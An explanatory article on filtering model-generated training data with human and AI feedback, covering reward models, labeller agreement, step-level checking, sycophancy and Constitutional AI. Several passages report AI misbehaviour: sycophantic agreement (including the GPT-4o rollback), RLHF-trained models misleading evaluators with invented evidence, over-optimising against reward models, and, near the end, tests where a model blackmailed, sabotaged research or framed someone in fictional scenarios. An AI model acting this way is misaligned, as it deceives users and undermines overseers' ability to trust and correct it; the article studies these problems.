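# Using Human and AI Feedback to Filter Model-Generated Training Data

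## What feedback has to sort out in model-generated data

Model-generated data, also called synthetic data, is text or other output from a model, called the generator, that developers may use to train the same model or a different one. This output mixes good work with mistakes, so developers filter it before training. The filter can be a person, a program that checks answers, a second model that scores them, or some combination.

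Cost is the main reason for training on model output. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers the later stages of language-model training, Lambert describes synthetic data as far cheaper than human data and easier to revise. He writes that it became practical with GPT-4-class models, because earlier models were too unreliable to write or check training data. Models now write new prompts, answer them, compare the answers and discard bad ones. Synthetic datasets have grown accordingly. Alpaca, a Stanford dataset from 2023, had roughly 10 million training tokens (words or pieces of words), while OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of synthetic reasoning, has about 10 billion.

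Model output also fills gaps where human examples are scarce or expensive. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* cites Meta's Llama 3.1, whose developers used synthetic data for reasoning over long texts, multilingual examples and tool use such as web search. But according to Lambert, the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still create the reference answers that everyone measures progress against.

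### What can be wrong with the output

False statements are the most familiar fault. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues on statistical grounds that the usual training objectives would lead to plausible falsehoods even if the training text contained no errors, so model output still needs checking after the source text has been cleaned. The falsehoods also tend to look right to a reader who doesn't already know the facts. *FactNet* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, both now old, with questions about 2,000 facts. Of the wrong answers, 34% confused related entities with similar names, 28% swapped one date for another (a death date for a birth date, say), and 24% gave a wrong number in the right units.

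A model can also reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected such cases from a small model whose training had rewarded only final answers, and sorted them into six types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. The most common type, with 34 instances, was a step taken without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 21 were "miracle steps", where the solution jumps to the correct result with no derivation.

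Memorisation probably explains many of the jumps. When the researchers made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 top candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other types. Mang and colleagues also found unsound solutions from larger models, in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. They tested these models on 32 questions chosen because every correct answer from the small model had been unsound, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems. Still, a model that trains on such solutions practises writing derivations around answers it has memorised.

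Unsafe content and poor style also need their own checks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human judgements. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. It still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. A hedging answer may contain no false statements, so a fact-checker would pass it.

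Lost variety is harder to detect, since each answer may be fine on its own. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and scored similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

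Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original comparison used too low a baseline, answers to unrelated prompts. Among answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original data pass 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess remains after this correction. Their own data also show plenty of concentration, with 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models using a river, although time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

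They also pointed out that nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts are. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) has since measured this and reports a similarity of 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.857 between answers from one model. The loss of variety therefore looks real, though smaller than the first figures suggested, and sampling one model repeatedly recovers less variety than switching models. Repeated training on unselected output can end in model collapse, a progressive loss of both quality and variety.

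### How feedback enters training

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on prompts paired with answers so that those answers become more probable. The model learns whatever the answers contain, including their faults.

Many requests have no single right answer, and for these, people find it easier to compare answers. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The two answers and the label form a preference pair. Developers train a reward model on thousands of these pairs to give any new answer a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model being trained so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that a model supplies the labels or scores.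 This model is often a judge model, which is a language model instructed to compare answers against written criteria.

A reward model is most reliable on text like the text it was fitted to, so developers usually charge the trained model for moving away from its starting point. The measure is KL divergence, which tells how far one model's output distribution has moved from another's. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the first model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and it is zero when the models are identical. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this reward for a summary y of a post x:

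$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score, π^RL is the model in training, π^SFT is the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If training has doubled the probability of a summary, the penalty lowers that summary's score by β log 2, or about 0.69β.

Developers thus use feedback to select examples before training and to weight outputs during reinforcement learning. In selection, each candidate (one of several outputs for the same prompt) goes into the dataset or stays out, and developers can inspect the finished dataset. In reinforcement learning, each score raises or lowers the probability of an output. The generator changes with each update, so the reward model keeps scoring text that nobody had labelled. A wrong selection decision leaves one bad example in the dataset, but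 a systematic mistake in the reward is worse because training can move the model towards the outputs that trigger the mistake.

The method began outside language with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and fitted a reward function to their choices. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which people can recognise far more easily than they can program it. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, using nearly 65,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to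 instructions of all kinds, and labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, and AI feedback became an alternative to human labels.

### Is judging easier than producing?

All of these methods assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. A standard example from computer science is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one in a large network may take an enormous search. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit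 Reward Model?* (2025) proves something similar for language models. A model can learn to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones while its probability of writing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor, so a negligible probability can stay negligible.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a good judge can recover from a model's outputs. The experiment trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, a task with a known correct answer. When the model took the likeliest next token at each step, its answer was within 1% of the truth on 20.2% of test problems. When it generated 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that close on 60.4% of problems. That figure is a ceiling, because reaching it requires a checker that already has the correct answers. Using the model's own probabilities to choose among the 50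 gave an accuracy of 19.2%, so the model's confidence did not identify the good answers it had generated.

The evidence is more mixed for facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models a set of invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then changed the answers and trained the models only on the new versions, the models produced the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct too. Such a model would accept outdated statements if used as a judge.

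Leike and colleagues note that judging an answer to a yes/no question is no easier than answering the question. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This helps only if the judge can follow the explanation, which is harder when answers are long. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, asked several models, including GPT-4o, to detect flawed steps in solutions with correct final answers. None did well, so the researchers had people read the solutions line by line. Newer judges may do better, but someone still has to verify that.

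Human annotators cannot always judge specialised answers. Mang and colleagues had to discard four problems because the annotators could not solve them or were unsure how to read the solution. A judge may also reward a persuasive answer for the impression it makes, though the evidence for this is indirect. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in earlier work gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. In their own project, differences in length accounted for about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and supervised models at the larger model size, although a longer summary can also be better.

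### Two rates that describe a filter

No judge is perfect, so it matters how many mistakes a judge makes and of which kind. Feng and colleagues describe a filter with two numbers. The true-pass rate, φ, is the share of good candidates it keeps. The false-pass rate, ψ, is the share of bad candidates it keeps. A perfect filter has φ = 1 and ψ = 0, and using no filter amounts to φ = ψ = 1.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and a filter keeps a fraction φ = 0.9 of the right answers and ψ = 0.2 of the wrong ones. The filtered set then has 0.9 × 700 = 630 right answers and 0.2 × 300 = 60 wrong ones.

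| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Kept | 630 | 60 | 8.7% |
| Discarded | 70 | 240 | |

The error rate falls from 30% to 60/690, or 8.7%, at the price of 70 good answers. In general, if a share p of the candidates is wrong, the share of wrong answers among those kept is

$$p' = \frac{p\,\psi}{p\,\psi + (1-p)\,\phi}$$

Only the ratio of ψ to φ affects this figure. A stricter filter with φ = 0.45 and ψ = 0.1 would also give 8.7%, but it would discard 385 good answers. If the discarded answers are mostly the unusual ones, the remaining data is also less varied.

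The two rates are meaningful only when "wrong" refers to a particular fault. A program that compares final answers with an answer key may have a ψ close to zero for wrong results, but its ψ is 1 for right results with bad reasoning, because it keeps all of them. Neither rate measures repetition, because both describe decisions about one candidate at a time, and a thousand acceptable answers can all be versions of the same answer.

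In practice, developers start with the judge, collecting labels from people or another model. They then sample candidates, choose among them, and estimate φ and ψ on a checked sample before training on the selected data. After training, they look for errors that the filter scored highly, and often repeat the cycle with the new model as the generator. If they do, they also need to check whether the generator has passed on traits that even a correct filter lets through.

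## Collecting human judgements and training a reward model

To build a filter on human judgement, developers first choose the prompts and answers that people will judge. Ideally the prompts resemble those in the data to be filtered, and the answers come from the model that will generate that data, since a reward model does worst on unfamiliar text. Public datasets depart from this in different ways. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers acted as users and picked the more helpful reply. On the open website Chatbot Arena, real users vote between answers that usually come from two different models. Community Alignment asked people in five countries to choose among four answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people rewarded somewhat different things in each of the three datasets.

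The written instructions determine what labellers judge. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave two groups of crowdworkers the same outputs with different instructions. One group rated each output from 1 to 5 by how happy they would be with it as a user. The other group checked each output for ten kinds of error, including false statements, self-contradiction and refusal of a reasonable request. The researchers estimated that, of these errors, refusals lowered the overall rating the most and factual errors lowered it much less. A developer who wants to keep falsehoods out of a dataset should therefore ask labellers about falsehoods directly.

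A labeller can compare two answers, rate each answer on a scale, accept or reject it, or mark every step of its reasoning. Labellers do not need a shared standard to pick the better of two answers, but their choice does not show whether either is good enough to keep. Accept-or-reject labels do show this, provided that labellers use the same standard. Marking each step shows where an answer goes wrong, but takes the most work. Hosking and colleagues collected ratings but showed the outputs two at a time, because earlier research had found that labellers agree more when they see several outputs side by side.

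Developers also need to check that labellers are paying attention. Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that belonged to a different prompt, and labellers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. But the labellers also marked them as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement less true. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgements. Developers can also include questions with known answers and tell labellers immediately how they did. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a ratio of one such question to every four, and warns that the examples chosen for feedback can bias later labels.

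### Measuring agreement between labellers

To find out how consistent the labels are, developers give some items to several people. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare, since two people who almost never report an error will agree nearly all the time. Agreement coefficients therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

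Hosking and colleagues measured agreement between labellers with Gwet's AC1 and found 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, and 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to check. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) used Krippendorff's alpha on 100 summaries with three labellers each. Agreement was 0.56 for summaries that added information missing from the source, but only 0.19 for those that distorted what the source contained.

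These figures look much worse than Hosking's, but the two coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. Suppose two labellers each report errors in 5% of outputs and agree on 95% of them. Chance agreement is 0.905 under alpha, which gives a coefficient of about 0.47, and 0.095 under AC1, which gives 0.94. A reported coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names it and gives the frequency of the label.

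Disagreement also limits how accurate any reward model can be on held-out labels. Suppose that 85% of the time, each labeller picks the answer most people prefer. Two labellers then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of pairs. A reward model that always picked the answer most people prefer would match an individual labeller only 85% of the time.

### Fitting the reward model

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on the subject, derives the standard reward model from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score r, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B for prompt x becomes

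$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.3, the difference is 1 and the predicted preference for A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, adding a layer that turns its internal representation of the finished answer into one number. They then adjust the whole network to minimise this loss over the labelled pairs, where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one:

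$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The gradient on the scores is also about 2.7 times as large in the second case (0.73/0.27). A wrong label therefore has the most effect when the reward model already ranks the responses correctly. According to Lambert, developers typically make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

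If 73 out of 100 people choose A over B, this loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's, so the difference reflects how consistently people choose A. A spelling mistake that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger difference than a dangerous falsehood that half of them miss. The loss also stays the same if the same number is added to every score for a prompt. The scores therefore rank candidates for one prompt, but training doesn't ensure that a score of 2 means the same thing for different prompts. A developer who wants to keep everything above a cut-off needs some accept-or-reject labels to set it.

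Lambert also describes some variants. For Llama 2, Meta used labels that recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss. If the chosen answer rates 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin is 3, and a score difference of 1 still gives a loss of 2.13. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. When labellers rank several answers, each ranking yields many heavily overlapping pairs (six for four answers). The InstructGPT researchers kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training to prevent overfitting.

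Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it scores the chosen answer higher in held-out pairs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. But the held-out labels come from the same people as the training labels, so a reward model that copies their mistakes scores higher on this test. Benchmarks with independently checked answers partly fix this problem.

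### Labels on answers and labels on steps

A program can label solutions to problems with known answers without human help. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an outcome reward model as one that predicts the probability that the final answer is correct from the question and a solution. A process reward model predicts whether the next step is correct from the question and the steps so far.

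Outcome labels can miss mistakes in a solution that reaches the correct answer. For example, a solution might find 15% of 60 by saying that 10% of 60 is 6, that 5% is 4, and that 6 plus 4 is 9. The last two steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and 9 is the correct answer. An outcome label would therefore mark the solution correct, and training on it would reward both mistakes. A labeller who marks each step would pass the first and fail the other two. Outcome labels also lose information about failed solutions, because a solution with nine good steps and one bad one gets the same label as nonsense.

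Researchers distinguished the two kinds of label in 2022, but the current use of step labels goes back mainly to an OpenAI experiment. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of model-written maths solutions and trained a large process reward model on the labels. To avoid the cost of further human labelling, they then used this model to label solutions for a controlled comparison. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained three series of reward models on the same solutions. One series learned from the large model's label for each step, another from its label for the whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer.

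Step labels did best at every dataset size. Whole-solution verdicts from the large model clearly beat final-answer checks, which suggests that part of the advantage of step labels comes from not rewarding solutions that reach the right answer by luck. The rest presumably comes from identifying where a solution failed. Lightman and colleagues caution that their maths dataset may exaggerate the problem of lucky answers, so the comparison between step labels and whole-solution verdicts is the fairer guide to other subjects. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports 78.2% accuracy on the test problems for Lightman and colleagues' process-supervised approach.

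Later work has tried to avoid having people label each step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls human step labels reliable but expensive and hard to scale. One automatic method samples several continuations from each step and counts how many reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 and none after step 4, step 4 probably contains the error. This method can still pass a bad step if the continuations correct it or reach the answer by chance. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes similar estimates for agents, whose individual actions are often hard to call right or wrong. It also describes step checkers trained with formal verification tools. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* uses no step labels. Its model reasons about a solution, predicts whether it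 is correct, and is rewarded if the prediction is right. This training also improves step checking.

Step checking is also used outside maths. *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory protocols in biology and cites related work in medicine. But process reward models are still learned from imperfect labels. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that these models typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard maths sets, and do worse there than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a model trained directly against a process reward model can over-optimise, exploiting the reward model's quirks without reasoning any better.

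### Confident falsehoods

Labellers make mistakes, some of them systematic, whether they judge steps or whole answers. Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and had crowdworkers check the outputs for errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They then checked 300 of the outputs themselves.

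Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of the confident outputs, while the researchers reported them in 24.6%. For the cautious outputs, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The confident outputs thus contained more errors, but crowdworkers reported fewer of them. Assuming that every error the crowdworkers reported was real, their false-pass rate ψ was at least 91% for false answers written confidently and at least 43% for those written cautiously. These numbers are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style and were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but these limitations can't explain the whole gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

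Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-paid labellers, or several labellers per item with careful aggregation. A majority vote, however, can catch fewer errors than a single labeller would. If each of five labellers independently catches 9% of confident errors, a majority vote catches only 0.6%. Rejecting an answer if even one labeller objects would catch 38%, but would also raise more false alarms. Labellers who reliably look things up would help more than either rule.

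### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on seven model families, which agreed with a user's false belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user said "I believe the answer is X". To investigate whether human labels encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 answer pairs from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the human choice from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also predicted the choice, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

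They also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time when the correction was a bare statement. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a different reward model, used to train a version of Claude 1.3. Human labels can't be the only cause of sycophancy, since Claude 2 already showed some before reinforcement learning began.

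Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta object that agreement is often appropriate, because a user who is right should be told so. They had a model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was correct. They then measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The table gives this gap in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
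|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, it is larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured answers that endorsed users' invalid moral or interpersonal claims by a wide margin, while participants in Community Alignment slightly favoured correction. These differences make it hard to blame human labelling in general. It matters who the labellers are and what they are asked, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking each kind of claim separately before training. Even appropriate agreement carries some risk, because a reward model may learn to score agreement highly whether or not it is warranted.

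On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and too readily validating their doubts, anger and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, a thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer, and users who hold a false belief are poorly placed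 to mark down an answer that agrees with it.

### Convincing answers after training

The errors so far concern answers that people judge once. RLHF then trains a model towards whatever those people approve of, which may make its answers harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

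The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model trained to imitate people who had judged arguments of this kind with no time limit, and once with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to imitate the light testing that people did in a pilot study.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
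|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own few tests, which faulty programs often passed.

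The last two columns of the table are false-pass rates. If 30% of candidates are wrong and evaluators keep 90% of the good ones, a rise in ψ from 0.41 to 0.65 raises the error rate of the kept data from 16% to 24%. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. In a control run, the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. Accuracy then improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the rise in false passes.

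Giving the people who supply the training labels unlimited time did not prevent the rise in accepted errors, which was about the same with a reward model based on their judgements as with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. The evaluators had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people can do. Patient people can evidently do the task, since the correct answers in this dataset come from small groups of readers without a time limit. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' time or expertise, so whether more of either would have helped them resist the trained model's arguments is an open question.

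Developers can also show labellers a model-written critique of the answer they are judging. Checking a specific objection takes less effort than searching for an unknown flaw. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), found that labellers with such critiques spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), applied the approach to code. Their critic models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a critic made fewer of these false reports than the critic alone. Wen and colleagues note that most research on assisting evaluators has not tested the assistance on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most after RLHF.

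### Combining human and model labels

Careful human labels are too expensive for millions of pairs, so developers have looked for ways to make a small number more useful. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs, nearly all from public datasets, and kept 26 million. Human labellers followed written guidelines for each pair. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. They could consult language models but remained responsible for the verdict. The researchers reserved these human-labelled "gold" pairs for testing and trained the reward model on "silver" pairs labelled by language models.

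The researchers then used the reward model's mistakes to decide what to label next. For each gold pair, the number of similar unlabelled pairs they fetched depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice. They fetched up to eight if p was 0.5 or lower, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar gold pairs as examples. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the researchers extended the process to the remaining data without further human labels. They kept the pairs whose existing labels the reward model agreed with and sent the rest to the language models.

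The comparison of labelling methods is more useful than the final scores because it shows where the improvement came from. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Adding pairs that people had judged from only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. Giving labellers guidelines for each pair raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 74.2. People improved the data mainly when they had the means to check it. The three groups of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgement may not be a real improvement.

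Unguided language models did no better than unaided people, with a gain of 0.1 points. Showing the models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9 points. More data didn't make up for poor labels, since 12 million extra uncurated pairs failed to improve on the starting model. Liu and colleagues compared the methods only in the first of their eight rounds and with language models from 2025 or earlier. They suggest that those models' limits may explain why unguided labels helped so little.

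## Collecting judgements from another model

Judge models cost far less than human judges. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. At the model's price, a developer can have it judge every candidate instead of a sample.

Developers use judge models in four main ways. The judge can compare two answers, and developers then train a reward model on its choices, as they would on human choices. It can score a single answer, and developers use the score directly as a filter or a reward. It can criticise an answer and rewrite it, which repairs a candidate that a filter would have thrown away. It can also check an answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

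### Turning a verdict into a number

A prompt for comparing answers can be short. This one might follow a question about tax and two replies:

> Choose the reply that gets the tax rules right. Ignore length, tone and layout. If both contain mistakes, choose the one whose mistakes would cost the reader less. Write 1 or 2 and nothing else.

The judge's written choice doesn't show how close the decision was, but its token probabilities do. Suppose the judge gives the token "1" a probability of 0.70 and "2" a probability of 0.21, with the remaining 0.09 spread over other tokens. Its preference for reply 1 is then 0.70/(0.70 + 0.21), or 77%. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) labelled pairs this way and trained a reward model to reproduce the percentages. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 77% label corresponds to a score difference of 1.2 between the two replies.

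Lee and colleagues scored a single answer by asking the judge for a number from 1 to 10 and averaging the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. Another answer might also have 7 as its most likely score but average 6.8, so the weighted average can rank answers that would otherwise tie.

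Lambert notes that judges now more commonly explain their reasoning before choosing. This makes the final probabilities less informative, because the explanation usually names the winner, which pushes its probability close to 1.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had language models apply them. They started with a model they had trained on human feedback for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, so it often went along with harmful requests.

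They first had this model rewrite its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The researchers draw a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its answer.
3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism.
4. They repeat the criticism and rewriting with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
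5. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, and the benefit of later revisions was harder to see. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did about equally well when asked to revise without writing a criticism first, but smaller models did better with criticisms.

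In the next stage, a model labelled pairs of answers:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two answers, marked A and B. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
3. The researchers convert the probabilities of A and B into a percentage label, as in the tax example.
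4. They combine the 182,831 resulting labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and train one reward model on both.
5. They train the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning against that reward model.

Percentage labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned before labelling, its labels became overconfident, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the limit reduces the score difference for a 98% label from 3.9 to 0.4. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

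Crowdworkers judged the final model more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the test somewhat favoured it, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The earlier workers whose labels trained the other model had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion, so part of the improvement may come from clearer instructions.

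The AI labels also had side effects. With too much training, models became harsh or answered most harmful prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Changing a principle is much easier than collecting tens of thousands of new human labels, which is one of the method's main attractions.

### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

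In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, whereas the old one listed separate principles. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations, produce responses that fit its values and rank possible responses, all of which Anthropic can use to train later models.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares ways of preparing such data at Anthropic. The researchers tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, by then an old model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, used a judge model to keep only those where the assistant did not misbehave, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. This lowered the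 rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model was a poor guide to good behaviour in these scenarios.

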